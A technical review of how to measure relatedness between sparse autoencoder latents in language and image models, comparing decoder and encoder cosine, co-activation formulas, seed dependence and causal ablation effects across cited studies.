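An experiment on two public dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B tested whether latents with opposite meanings point in opposite directions, as one might expect if decoder vectors followed meaning closely. It used 20 pairs of latents whose explanations had opposite meanings, such as happy and sad. Their average cosine was close to that of random pairs, in both the encoder and the decoder.

The experiment also included a search for the most opposed decoder vectors in each dictionary. In layer 10, the lowest cosine was −0.99, between a latent for "Great" in titles and phrases and one for questions about measurements and unit conversions. The most aligned pairs were not much easier to understand. The top pair in layer 10, with a cosine of 0.92, was a latent for weather and outdoor conditions and one for scientific terminology. But in layer 20, two latents with a cosine of 0.83 both had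 explanations about the word "the".

A model can represent happiness and sadness as related even if the cosine between their decoder vectors is near zero. Let e and v be perpendicular unit vectors for emotion and pleasantness. If happy is (e + v)/√2 and sad is (e − v)/√2, they have the same emotion component and opposite pleasantness components. Their cosine is 0 because it combines both components into one number, and the two contributions cancel.

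The strongly opposed pairs probably arise for a different reason. A latent can't fire below zero, so an SAE needs two latents to represent both ends of one axis. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) scored latents that fire on a large share of tokens for this kind of pairing. The score came close to 1 only when both the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors were nearly opposite. Several of the opposed Gemma latents have vague explanations, such as "technical jargon and programming-related terms", which would suit latents that fire often. An explanation based on the strongest activations could easily miss the axis the pair shares.

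Strongly opposed latents were also rare in a much larger dictionary for GPT-4. Of about 256,000 latents, only 286 had a cosine below −0.9 with another latent, so most antonyms in such a dictionary can't point in opposite directions.

### Encoder or decoder?

Researchers who compare latents by direction usually use the decoder vector rather than the encoder vector. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* credits the idea to Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, by Zhang and Wang, gives the fullest argument for it, as part of a proposal for what a dictionary should be.

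Zhang and Wang want latents to form a set of "atomic interpretable units", in which each latent stands for one concept and each concept has one latent, so that none are redundant. They argue for detecting redundant latents by comparing decoder vectors, because the decoder determines what a latent represents, while the encoder only determines when it fires. They give three reasons for leaving the encoder out.

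Zhang and Wang give a geometric argument that a latent's encoder vector can't reliably point in a meaningful direction. A model's activations cluster around a mean direction, so a latent whose encoder vector was close to that direction would fire on nearly everything. For the latent to fire rarely, its encoder vector must be almost perpendicular to the mean. But being perpendicular to the mean rules out only one direction in thousands, and a negative offset c_j could also keep the latent from firing often. In their own measurements, encoder and decoder vectors were both nearly perpendicular to the mean, with median angles of 88–93° for encoders and 90–94° for decoders.

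*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests a better explanation for why a latent's encoder and decoder vectors differ. In SAEs trained on text embeddings, the two vectors differed more for latents with close neighbours in the decoder, probably because the encoder has to separate inputs that similar latents would otherwise both respond to. If so, encoder similarity would understate how similar two latents' contributions to the SAE's output are. The encoder vectors would also show how the SAE distinguishes the latents, which matters for judging whether they mean the same thing.

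Zhang and Wang also argue that training already removes redundant encoders. If two latents fire at the same strength h on the same inputs, the SAE could replace them with one latent that adds d_i + d_j, and so pay a smaller penalty. With decoder vectors of length one and a cosine of c, the pair pays 2h and the merged latent pays √(2 + 2c) h. The merged latent is cheaper when the decoder vectors differ, but when c = 1 both options cost 2h. The penalty therefore gives no reason to merge two latents that are identical in both vectors. (In designs that limit the number of active latents, merging would still free a place.)

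The data fit this objection. Among pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, the mean encoder cosine was 0.43 for the quarter of latents that contribute most to the total activation, and 0.66 for the rest. Across all pairs, the corresponding means were 0.06 and 0.11–0.14. Latents with similar decoders also tend to have similar encoders, which would be surprising if the encoder had no bearing on redundancy.

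Their last reason is that features with more similar decoder vectors tend to have explanations closer in meaning. Over 95,206 pairs from 136 SAEs, the rank correlation between decoder cosine and explanation similarity was 0.42, and it was positive in 130 of the 136 SAEs. This is good evidence that the two measures are related, but with a correlation of 0.42 they could still disagree on many pairs.

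### Same direction, different occasions

The clearest test of the argument comes from a pair of latents that Zhang and Wang found in a dictionary for Pythia-160M, a small open language model. One fires on "the", and the other on possessives such as "their" and "whose". Their decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.74, and their encoder vectors have a cosine of 0.21. In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. When Zhang and Wang added each decoder vector to the activation in prompts where neither latent was active, the changes to the output were almost the same, with a cosine of 0.94.

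Zhang and Wang use the term "feature sharding" for several latents adding the same direction in different contexts. They treat it as a form of redundancy, which is correct when the question is what the latents contribute. But a latent for "the" and a latent for possessives detect different things, and merging them would lose a distinction that matters to someone studying grammar. Decoder cosine is a good measure of redundancy in what latents add, but too coarse to be the only measure of redundancy in meaning.

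Other pairs behave similarly. Averaged over SAEs, 21.5% of pairs with aligned decoders fired at largely separate positions, and in 15.3% one latent's firings fell mostly within the other's. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* found much closer agreement in GPT-2, where decoder cosines above 0.5 explained 87% of the variation in activation similarity. But that study compared latents from two different dictionaries, where a latent and its counterpart can both fire on the same token. Latents in one dictionary jointly produce a single reconstruction, and the sparsity penalty favours leaving one of two similar latents silent. A strong link between direction and firing across dictionaries can therefore fail within one, and a later proof shows that decoder cosine and co-activation can vary independently.

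### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

Decoder cosine is exact for a given dictionary, but training another SAE on the same model can produce different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

The latents of two SAEs have no common order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. This test is stricter than decoder cosine similarity alone, and it would separate the latent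 for "the" from the latent for possessives.

Two SAEs for Pythia-160M, each with about 32,000 latents, shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B SAEs with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. Matching each latent to its closest counterpart, rather than one-to-one, barely changed the share for Pythia-160M. The share of latents that appeared in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained, and was still about 35% with nine.

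Some of the unmatched latents are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted its firing well (a score of 0.865). Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters embedded in longer words, often in other languages. Someone who trained only the second SAE could easily have missed the legal latent.

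The 30% and 42% figures depend on how the SAEs were trained. Overlap fell when the dictionary was larger or when more latents could fire at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with the standard penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies had found over 90% agreement between small standard dictionaries for GPT-2.

Paulo and Belrose counted shared latents and did not compare neighbourhoods, which are likely to change even more. At a 42% match rate, about four of a latent's ten nearest neighbours would have counterparts in another dictionary. The distances between shared latents can also change. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°, so if two latents each match their counterparts at that level, the angle between them could differ by as much as 91° from one dictionary to the other. Most good matches are closer than this, but researchers should still check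 a neighbourhood from one SAE against an SAE trained with a different seed before treating it as a fact about the model.

### Other inner products

Even with a fixed dictionary, the cosine depends on how one measures angles. The ordinary dot product gives every direction in activation space the same weight. A more general inner product is

⟨x, y⟩_M = xᵀ M y,

where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. The corresponding cosine is ⟨x, y⟩_M / √(⟨x, x⟩_M ⟨y, y⟩_M), and ordinary cosine is the case in which M is the identity matrix. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. If we stretch the first axis by a factor of three, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8.

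The SAE's training loss measures reconstruction error with ordinary distance, which is a reason to compute cosines between decoder vectors with the ordinary dot product. The language model doesn't give us a similar reason. If we ignore the normalisation steps between layers, we could multiply everything written to the residual stream by an invertible matrix A, and everything that reads from it by the inverse of A. The model would compute the same outputs, but each decoder vector d_i would become A d_i, and the angles between these vectors could change. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling are guaranteed to preserve every cosine.

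One alternative to ordinary cosine is to rescale the space so that activations vary equally in every direction, which would stop a few high-variance axes from dominating the comparison. Another is to choose an inner product that reflects meaning. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) describes work that looks for a transformation after which the ordinary inner product represents similarity between concepts. A third is to give more weight to directions that strongly affect the output, since ordinary cosine can miss causal links between latents. Each choice could give a latent different neighbours even if the model and dictionary stay the same.

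## Relatedness by co-activation

Co-activation compares latents by when they fire, which decoder cosine doesn't measure. Computing it requires running text through the model, since the SAE's weights alone don't determine it. A researcher has to decide which texts to use, how close together two firings must be to count as joint, and which formula to apply, and each decision can change a latent's neighbours.

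### Three formulas

Suvorikova and colleagues use the formula

ρ(j, k) = E[h_j h_k] / √(E[h_j²] E[h_k²]),

where E is the average over all tokens in the texts. This is the cosine between two long lists of numbers, one with the activation of latent j on every token and the other with that of latent k. Since activations can't be negative, ρ runs from 0, when the latents never fire on the same token, to 1, when one activation is always the same multiple of the other. The measure is "uncentred" because, unlike ordinary correlation, it doesn't subtract each latent's average activation first.

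Two other common measures depend only on whether each latent fires. Suppose that the texts contain N units, which may be tokens or longer passages. Latent j fires in n_j of them, latent k in n_k, and both in n_jk. The Jaccard overlap is

J = n_jk / (n_j + n_k − n_jk),

the share of units with at least one of the latents that have both. The phi coefficient is

φ = (N n_jk − n_j n_k) / √(n_j (N − n_j) n_k (N − n_k)),

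which is the ordinary correlation between two yes/no variables. It is zero when the latents fire together exactly as often as chance predicts, and negative when they do so less often.

### Rare latents and strong firings

The three formulas can give very different values for the same pair. In these examples, each latent fires at a constant strength:

| Pair of latents | ρ | Jaccard | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
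| Unrelated, each firing on half of all tokens | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Unrelated, each firing on 0.1% of tokens | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| One on 10% of tokens, the other on 0.1% and only with the first | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Never together, each firing on half of all tokens | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Never together, each firing on 0.1% of tokens | 0 | 0 | −0.001 |

Only phi corrects for chance co-activation. With ρ, a latent that fires on much of the text looks somewhat related to every other latent, so it can appear in neighbourhoods where it doesn't belong. But phi is a weak measure of whether two rare latents tend not to fire together, because they would almost never do so by chance anyway.

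All three values are low for a rare latent that fires only alongside a common one. The overlap coefficient, n_jk / min(n_j, n_k), is 1 for that pair, so it is better for finding narrow latents inside broad ones. The simple matching coefficient, the share of units on which the two latents are both active or both inactive, is a poor choice for rare latents because two latents that each fire on 0.1% of tokens and never together would score 0.998.

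Rare latents also make the estimates noisy. Suppose two latents each fire on five of a million tokens and share one by chance. Their Jaccard overlap is 1/9, or 0.11, and phi is about 0.2. A given pair has only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of sharing a token this way, but a dictionary of 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs. If all its latents were this rare, about 3,400 pairs would share a token by chance.

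Only ρ depends on how strongly the latents fire. For example, two latents might each fire on 100 tokens but share only one. If both fire at strength 10 on the shared token and at strength 1 on the others, their Jaccard overlap is 1/199, or 0.005, while ρ is 100/199, or 0.50. Templeton and colleagues found that latents become less specific at low strengths, which is a reason to give strong firings more weight. With Jaccard or phi, one can instead raise the threshold for counting a latent as firing. *The Geometry of Concepts* used a threshold of 1 for every latent. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) set a separate threshold for each latent, based on how strongly it usually fires.

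### Token, window or document

Two latents that never fire on the same token may still fire in the same sentence or document. Counting over these longer units also raises the Jaccard overlap expected by chance. If two unrelated latents each fire on a random 0.1% of tokens, their overlap over single tokens is 0.0005. A given latent fires at least once in a block of 256 tokens with probability 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶, or 0.23, which raises the overlap to 0.13. For documents of 1,024 tokens, the overlap would be 0.47, while phi would be zero at all three lengths.

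Winnicki and colleagues compared four units of text (sentence, paragraph, subchapter and chapter) in a biology textbook, using an SAE from a public collection for Gemma 2. They kept only latents with a clear connection to biology. A latent counted as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there passed its threshold, and in a larger unit if it was present in any of that unit's sentences. They then linked each latent to the latents it had the highest Jaccard overlap with.

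When the unit was a sentence, 87% of the total link weight was between latents that belonged mainly to the same chapter, compared with 81% for paragraphs, 58% for subchapters and 23% for chapters. A latent counts as active in a chapter if it fires there even once, so latents for quite different topics can have the same record when the unit is a chapter. However, clusters of latents matched the book's chapters slightly better with paragraphs than with sentences. The selection of latents favoured those concentrated in particular parts of the book, which probably raised the scores. But the same latents were used for every unit, so the selection can't explain the drop from sentences to chapters.

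### Companions and alternatives

Co-activation links concepts that occur together, even if they are different kinds of thing. In articles about weddings, a latent for brides and a latent for venues would fire in many of the same passages, so they could be close neighbours when co-activation is measured by passage. Winnicki and colleagues found a link between a latent for "yellow" and one for national parks, because the sentences that activated both were mostly about Yellowstone.

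*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* searched for unexpected pairs of this kind over whole documents. It used normalised pointwise mutual information,

log[p_jk / (p_j p_k)] / (−log p_jk),

where p_j, p_k and p_jk are the shares of documents in which latent j, latent k and both of them fire. The value is 0 for independent latents and 1 for latents that always appear in the same documents. In a sample of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, latents for questions and answers co-occurred with latents for software. The documents behind this link were discussions in the style of Stack Exchange, a major source for the Pile. Biographical latents co-occurred with latents for categories because Wikipedia articles contain both. These links are real, but they may say more about where the text came from than about the model. A few documents can be enough to create one. The method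 also recovered correlations that the researchers had planted in ten of 1,000 texts, such as Croatian writing full of emojis.

Co-activation can also separate latents that represent alternatives of the same kind. A token can be "Monday" or "Tuesday" but not both, so a latent that fires only on "Monday" and one that fires only on "Tuesday" have a co-activation of 0 when it is counted over tokens, even if their decoder vectors share a large "day" component. They might be close neighbours when it is counted over documents, since timetables and diaries often mention several days.

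*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* used a similar pattern to identify "feature families". It normalised the co-occurrence counts by how often the latents fire and joined the latents into a tree along the strongest links. In such a family, the narrower latents fire with a general parent but rarely with one another. A list of one narrow latent's neighbours would therefore include the parent but might miss the siblings, which the tree connects through the parent.

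Low co-activation doesn't rule out redundancy. In Pythia-160M, the latents for "the" and for possessives had nearly the same effect on the output but a Jaccard overlap of only 0.02.

High overlap is a better sign of redundancy, though it isn't conclusive. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) arranged the latents of SAEs for two image models in hierarchies and computed the Jaccard index between siblings. About 1,700 latents for CLIP and 700 for DINO had an index above 0.5 with their closest sibling. Most were at the lower levels of the hierarchies, where it was hard to tell redundant latents from merely similar ones.

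### One parent and four children

Feature splitting can give latents identical directions but little or no co-activation. Suppose one dictionary has a parent latent that fires at strength z, and a second dictionary replaces it with four children. Each child fires at strength z, but only on its own part of the parent's inputs. All five latents have the same decoder vector d. Exactly one child fires on each input that would activate the parent, so both dictionaries contribute the same z d to the reconstruction.

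Call the average squared activation of a latent its energy. If the parent has energy m and the children have equal energies, each child has m/4. The product of the parent's activation and a child's is z² on that child's inputs and 0 everywhere else, so its average is also m/4. Therefore

ρ(parent, child) = (m/4) / √(m · m/4) = 1/2.

The decoder cosine between the parent and each child is 1. Any two children also have a decoder cosine of 1, but their co-activation is 0 because they never fire on the same token.

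Suvorikova and colleagues give a general formula for such a split: a child with energy m_i has a co-activation of √(m_i/m) with a parent of energy m. A child with 70% of the parent's energy would have a co-activation of 0.84, and one with 10% would have 0.32. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained has eleven "San Francisco" latents. If a latent split cleanly into that many equal parts, each would have a co-activation of 0.30 with the parent. Co-activation with the parent falls as the split gets finer, even though the children together reproduce the parent exactly.

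A ρ of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret on its own, because it could come from a clean four-way split or from two unrelated latents that each fire on half of all tokens. The whole set of values is more informative, because in a clean split the squares of the parent's co-activations with its children add up to 1. One could therefore check whether a group of candidates accounts for all of the parent's activity. Real splits are rarely this clean, since the children may overlap and their decoder vectors usually differ.

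Features can also be active together without pointing in similar directions. *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025) built a dictionary for CLIP image embeddings in which each concept has its own group of vectors. Vectors from the same group were generally active together more often than vectors from different groups, but their average cosine was −0.056, slightly below the average of 0.000 between groups. Vectors that can be combined capture more of a concept's variety if they point in different directions. However, the training used concept labels, so ordinary SAEs may not show the same pattern.

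### Clusters in decoder space

Latents that fire in the same passages tend to lie closer together in decoder space, at least at a coarse scale. *The Geometry of Concepts* tested this in 2024 with an SAE of about 16,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The researchers ran up to 1,024 tokens from each of 50,000 Pile documents through the model. They divided the text into 256-token blocks and counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same block. They then used spectral clustering to group the latents by co-occurrence alone.

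With two clusters, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the English cluster split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. All five co-occurrence measures the researchers tried produced a cluster for code and mathematics, and phi best matched decoder geometry.

They tested that match in two ways. First, they clustered the latents again by decoder cosine and measured the mutual information between the two sets of clusters, which is how much knowing one set tells you about the other. It was 954 standard deviations above the average for randomly shuffled labels. Second, they trained a classifier to predict a latent's co-occurrence cluster from its decoder vector. On latents held out from training, its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the average for random vectors.

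These results are unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is. With thousands of latents, the agreement between shuffled clusters varies so little that even a modest real agreement would be many standard deviations from the shuffled average. The clusters are also so broad that two latents can both belong to the code cluster without being among each other's ten nearest neighbours. Using blocks of 256 tokens makes grouping by topic more likely. The main tests also covered only one SAE. A separate comparison found that latents with a higher decoder cosine tended to have a higher phi, but the link was weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12.

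The study didn't explain why the two kinds of cluster match. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, offer a possible reason. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each stretch of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia text, then trained a small autoencoder to compress these records and rebuild them. If f_i is 1 when word i is present and w_i is the word's direction in the compressed space, the autoencoder rebuilds the record as

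f̂_i = max(0, ‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i).

When an autoencoder rebuilds a word, the interference is the sum of the contributions from other words. If "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, giving them similar directions lets the presence of one help rebuild the other. When the autoencoder had 200 dimensions, words of the same kind formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights. The months formed a circle, as they do in language models.

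Months are correlated in these records because a long stretch of text often mentions several of them. If each record covered a single token, no two months would occur together. The experiment shows that co-occurrence over long passages can produce such geometry in a small autoencoder. Language models may also arrange their features for other reasons.

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes "incidental interference" between features that rarely or never occur in the same input. Such features can share directions with little harm, because the model seldom has to represent them at once. Two latents with close decoder vectors could therefore fire together often or almost never.

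### The same latents on different texts

Co-activation can change with the texts even when the dictionary and the formula stay fixed. Suvorikova and colleagues tested this with five SAEs for TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on children's stories. The SAEs differed only in their random seed, and each had 64 latents, of which at most 16 could fire on a token. The test texts were 768 story openings about animals and 768 about family.

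For each pair of SAEs, they calculated a transport cost, which is the average mismatch, 2(1 − ρ), after matching the energy of one SAE's latents to the energy of the other's with as little mismatch as possible. They added a penalty that spreads the matches over more latents. The mean cost was 1.028 on the animal texts and 1.054 on the family texts, a difference of 0.026 (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.030). All ten pairs of SAEs had a higher cost on the family texts. The average co-activation of matched latents was about 0.49 on the animal texts and 0.47 on the family texts. Part of the cost comes from the penalty, since even an SAE compared with itself had a cost of about 0.38.

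Comparing decoder vectors alone gives the same result for both topics, because the vectors don't depend on the texts. But changes in co-activation account for only about 36% of the difference in cost. The rest comes from changes in how the total energy is distributed among the latents. When the researchers paired the latents one to one and weighted every pair equally, the average ρ was 0.570 on both topics, though the share of latents with a close counterpart (ρ of at least 0.7) fell from 30.9% on animals to 28.7% on family.

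78% of the difference remained without the words that define the topics, which made up 3.4% of the token positions, so those words were not the main cause. The result may be specific to this small model. With ten SAEs each for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, the confidence intervals for the difference all included zero.

A small overall difference can also result from changes that cancel out. In five GPT-2 SAEs with 3,072 latents each, changes in co-activation raised the cost on family texts by 0.0027 and changes in energy lowered it by 0.0029. The experiment compared latents across dictionaries, so it doesn't show how much a latent's neighbourhood within one dictionary would change with the topic.

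In the larger models, latents that together had about 10% of the energy on neutral stories accounted for 28–40% of the transport cost. Latents that are weak or rare in one set of texts can therefore account for much of the disagreement between SAEs in another.

### Changes within a phrase

Adding a single adjective can change which latents fire on a noun. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put nouns into the sentence "This is a ..." and then added up to five adjectives before each noun. Typically, 20–60% of the latents active on the bare noun stopped firing on it, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel and one might expect the colour only to add latents. The loss grew with the number of adjectives. The pattern was similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

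Absorption, in which a more specific latent replaces a general one, could explain some of these losses, but SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed much the same losses. Many of the missing latents had been detectable on the noun in earlier layers. About 80% of these were now close to zero before the encoder's cut-off was applied, which suggests that they had faded instead of being pushed strongly below it.

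Bolik and colleagues compared whole sets of active latents, not the co-activation of pairs, but losses of this size could affect pairs considerably. If 40% of latents dropped out independently, only 36% of the pairs that fired together on the bare noun would still do so after the adjective. The effect would depend on the co-activation formula. A latent that falls from just above the cut-off to just below it changes from present to absent in a Jaccard or phi count, but it hardly changes ρ, which gives weak firings little weight.

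## Relatedness by causal effect

Decoder cosine and co-activation don't measure how the rest of the model uses a latent's contribution. To measure this, researchers have to change the latent and run the model again. This can show that one latent affects another. For example, a latent that detects an opening bracket might strengthen a later one that predicts a closing bracket. The experiments can also show that two latents change the model's output in the same way, as when two latents for different kinds of opening bracket both make a closing bracket more likely.

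Two latents may be called causally related because one drives the other or because they have similar effects on the output. Causal similarity measures only the second relation, and neither relation implies the other. A latent can drive another latent and still affect the output quite differently. Two latents in the same dictionary are computed from the same activation at the same time, so neither drives the other on that token, but removing either one may have the same effect on the output.

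### The ablation effect

Suvorikova and colleagues define causal similarity in terms of ablation. Let F be the part of the model that turns the activation a(x) into an output, such as the logits, which are the scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token. The ablation effect of latent j is the change in the output when we remove the latent's contribution:

e_j(x) = F(a(x) − h_j(x) d_j) − F(a(x)).

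If the output is the logits, e_j(x) has one number for each token in the vocabulary. The causal similarity of latents j and k is

s(j, k) = E[e_j(x) · e_k(x)] / √(E[‖e_j(x)‖²] E[‖e_k(x)‖²]),

where E is again the average over a stated set of texts. It runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the two effects are always the same apart from a constant positive factor, and −1 when they are always opposite in the same sense. A latent whose effects are ten times as large as another's can still have a causal similarity of 1 with it, so a high value doesn't mean that one could replace the other.

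Removing a latent that isn't firing changes nothing, so two latents that never fire on the same input have a causal similarity of 0, whatever each does when it fires. The latents for "the" and for possessives in Pythia-160M have nearly the same effect when added to the same prompts, but they rarely fire together, so their causal similarity over ordinary text would probably be low. Adding the vectors compares only the latents' effects, while causal similarity also depends on how often they fire together.

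The results also depend on which output F returns. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it counts as an effect if F returns logits. Subtracting the average logit first would remove this problem. F can also cover more than one token. If we ablate each latent throughout a passage and compare the outputs for the whole passage, two latents that fire on different words can have a causal similarity above zero, because both can affect a later word.

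Measuring these effects takes a lot of computation. Hundreds of latents can fire on a single token, and each would need an extra run through the later layers, whereas co-activation needs only one run for all the latents. If the later layers, F, were linear, causal similarity would be co-activation multiplied by a cosine between transformed decoder vectors, but in a language model they are not linear.

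### Why observation isn't enough

Observing when latents fire can't determine what they cause, even with unlimited data. Suppose that two latents always fire together at the same strength h, and that the score of some answer is always 2h. Each latent might contribute h, or the first might contribute 2h and the second nothing. Both accounts fit the observations equally well. Ablating the second latent would distinguish them, because the score would fall to h in the first case and stay at 2h in the second.

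*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the same point about scores used to find the latents behind a behaviour. Such a score can rank latents, but it doesn't show how much a particular edit would change the output. Two models of the output can both fit all the data and still differ along a direction the data don't cover.

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small over 10 million tokens. They found a chain of latents about panic and fear running through the first six layers, with correlations of at least 0.96 from one layer to the next. They also found a layer 2 latent for Estonia that almost never fired unless two layer 1 latents did too, one for the Baltic region and one for place names. The Estonia latent could be computing a logical AND of the other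 two, or all three could be responding separately to the same words.

Balcells and colleagues ablated some latents in earlier layers and measured the change in latents in later layers. The correlation between two latents was only weakly related to the effect of ablating the earlier one. They concluded that the links they found between latents often reflect causation but should be treated primarily as correlations. They had also tried comparing latents across layers by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, but dropped this after unpromising early results.

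*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a further weakness of decoder cosine. An SAE can learn a decoder vector that points in the right direction for a feature, while the latent almost never fires for that feature because other latents fill the limited number of active slots. Ablating the latent then has little or no effect. Across two SAEs, the correlation between a decoder vector's match with its target direction and the specificity of the latent's ablation effect was 0.657, so the match is informative but can't replace ablation.

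### Links between layers

The largest test of decoder cosine as a guide to causal links comes from Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. It concerns latents that change other latents, so it doesn't measure causal similarity. Most of the work was on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Like the other layers, this one adds two outputs to the residual stream, one from attention and one from a feed-forward network called the MLP:

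residual stream after layer 8 ≈ residual stream after layer 7 + attention output + MLP output.

Droste and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the residual stream after layer 7, on the MLP output of layer 8, and on the residual stream after layer 8. Each had 33,024 latents, of which 100 could fire on a token. They then looked for triples of the form

s + v → t,

in which s is a state latent from the earlier residual stream, v is an update latent from the MLP output, and t is a target latent from the later residual stream. The idea is that the state and the update together predict the target.

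They ran 20 million tokens through the model and stored the 64 most active latents of each kind on each token. They measured how much the MLP changed each target by running the target encoder on the residual stream with and without the MLP output. On each token they kept only the triples with the largest product of the strength of s, the strength of v and the change in t, which still left 199 million candidates.

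The next step was to look for targets that depended on the combination. For each triple they computed

[E(h_t | s, v) − E(h_t | s) − E(h_t | v) + E(h_t)] / std(h_t),

where E(h_t | s, v) is the average strength of the target on tokens where both s and v fire, and std(h_t) is its standard deviation. The score is zero if the increases associated with s and v simply add up. After discarding triples with too little data and pruning the rest, Droste and colleagues had 262,735 triples.

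Up to this point the evidence was only correlational. For the causal test, they took 4 million tokens, found the places where s and v both fired, and subtracted v's contribution from the MLP output. They then ran the target encoder on the altered residual stream to get a new strength h̃_t, and computed

A = [E(h_t | s, v) − E(h̃_t | s, v)] / std(h_t).

They called an effect strong if A was at least 2 or at most −2, so the target could become either weaker or stronger.

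Of the 262,735 triples, 38,125 (14.5%) had a strong effect. In 88.0% of these, the target's decoder vector had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with those of both the state and the update. In 62.1%, both similarities were below 0.4. Searching for causal links by looking for similar decoder vectors would therefore have missed most of the strong ones in this set.

A high cosine between the update and the target was still good evidence of a strong effect. Among the 3,211 triples with a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% had a strong effect, compared with about 14% of the remaining triples. In these high-cosine cases, the MLP probably writes the target's direction straight into the residual stream. But they made up only 6% of all triples with strong effects, so searching for links by high cosine alone would miss most of them.

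The result was weaker for a larger model. Droste and colleagues repeated the search between layers 21 and 22 of Gemma-3-4B with published SAEs, but tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 triples. Of the 12,139 with strong effects, 53.6% had both cosines below 0.7, and 18.9% had both below 0.4. The 30,000 triples with the highest update-target cosines included 68.2% of the strong ones, while the 30,000 with the highest state-target cosines included 13.8%. Because they tested only top-ranked triples, these percentages don't show how many links cosine would miss in the full set.

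### What the ablations establish

Part of the failure of cosine may come from comparing the wrong vectors. When we remove an update latent from the MLP output, the number that the target's encoder computes before its cut-off changes by

−h_v (u_t · d_v),

where u_t is the target's encoder vector. The target's decoder vector d_t doesn't appear in this formula. Encoder and decoder vectors often point in rather different directions, so the cosine between d_v and u_t would be a fairer cheap test than the cosine between d_v and d_t. It would also need no ablation. (In these SAEs, removing v can also affect the target indirectly, by changing which latents are among the 100 that fire.)

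Effects counted as "strong" can also vary widely in size. If a latent fires at a constant strength h on a share p of all tokens, its standard deviation over all tokens is h√(p(1 − p)). For a target that fires on 0.1% of tokens, two standard deviations would be only about 6% of its usual strength, so a triple could pass the test even if the ablation barely weakened the target. The 88.0% would be easier to interpret alongside the share of the target's strength that each ablation removed.

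The main ablation removed only the update latent v. It shows that v affects the target t on tokens where the state latent s is present, but not that s is necessary. In a smaller experiment, Droste and colleagues tested part of this by ablating state latents and measuring the update latents. In 91.9% of 4,096 highly ranked pairs, the update changed by at least two standard deviations. This supports a chain in which the state affects the update and the update affects the target. Showing that the two work together would also require comparing v's effect on t with and without s.

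### Similar directions and similar effects

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether latents with similar decoder vectors also change an image model's output in the same way. He trained SAEs from five random seeds in each of three settings, using the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP, and matched latents one to one between seeds by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. He then ablated each latent and its match separately on 500 held-out images and compared the changes in the model's output.

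Li measured the difference between the two effects as

ε = Σ ‖e_k − e_j‖² / Σ ‖e_j‖²,

where the sums run over the images, and counted a pair as a match in effect if ε was at most 0.25. This is closely related to causal similarity. If r is the overall size of k's effects divided by that of j's, and s is their causal similarity over the same images, then

ε = 1 + r² − 2rs.

If a pair has causal similarity s, its smallest possible error is 1 − s², so it can pass only if s is at least 0.87. Even when s is 1, the pair passes only if k's effects are between 0.5 and 1.5 times the size of j's.

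In a middle layer of DINOv2, 12% of matched pairs passed, compared with 41% in a late layer of SigLIP and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. When Li shuffled the matches among the trained latents, no pair passed. All the passing pairs in these three settings had cosines above 0.7 for both their decoder vectors and their encoder vectors. But in the middle layer of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs that met this condition failed.

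A stricter rule worked much better. Li predicted that a pair would pass if its decoder cosine was at least 0.96 and its encoder cosine at least 0.71. The prediction was wrong for at most 3.4% of the pairs in any setting. Geometry can therefore reliably indicate shared effects when the match is very close, at least for counterparts in separately trained dictionaries. Latents within one dictionary are a harder case, because they may have similar directions but activate on different inputs.

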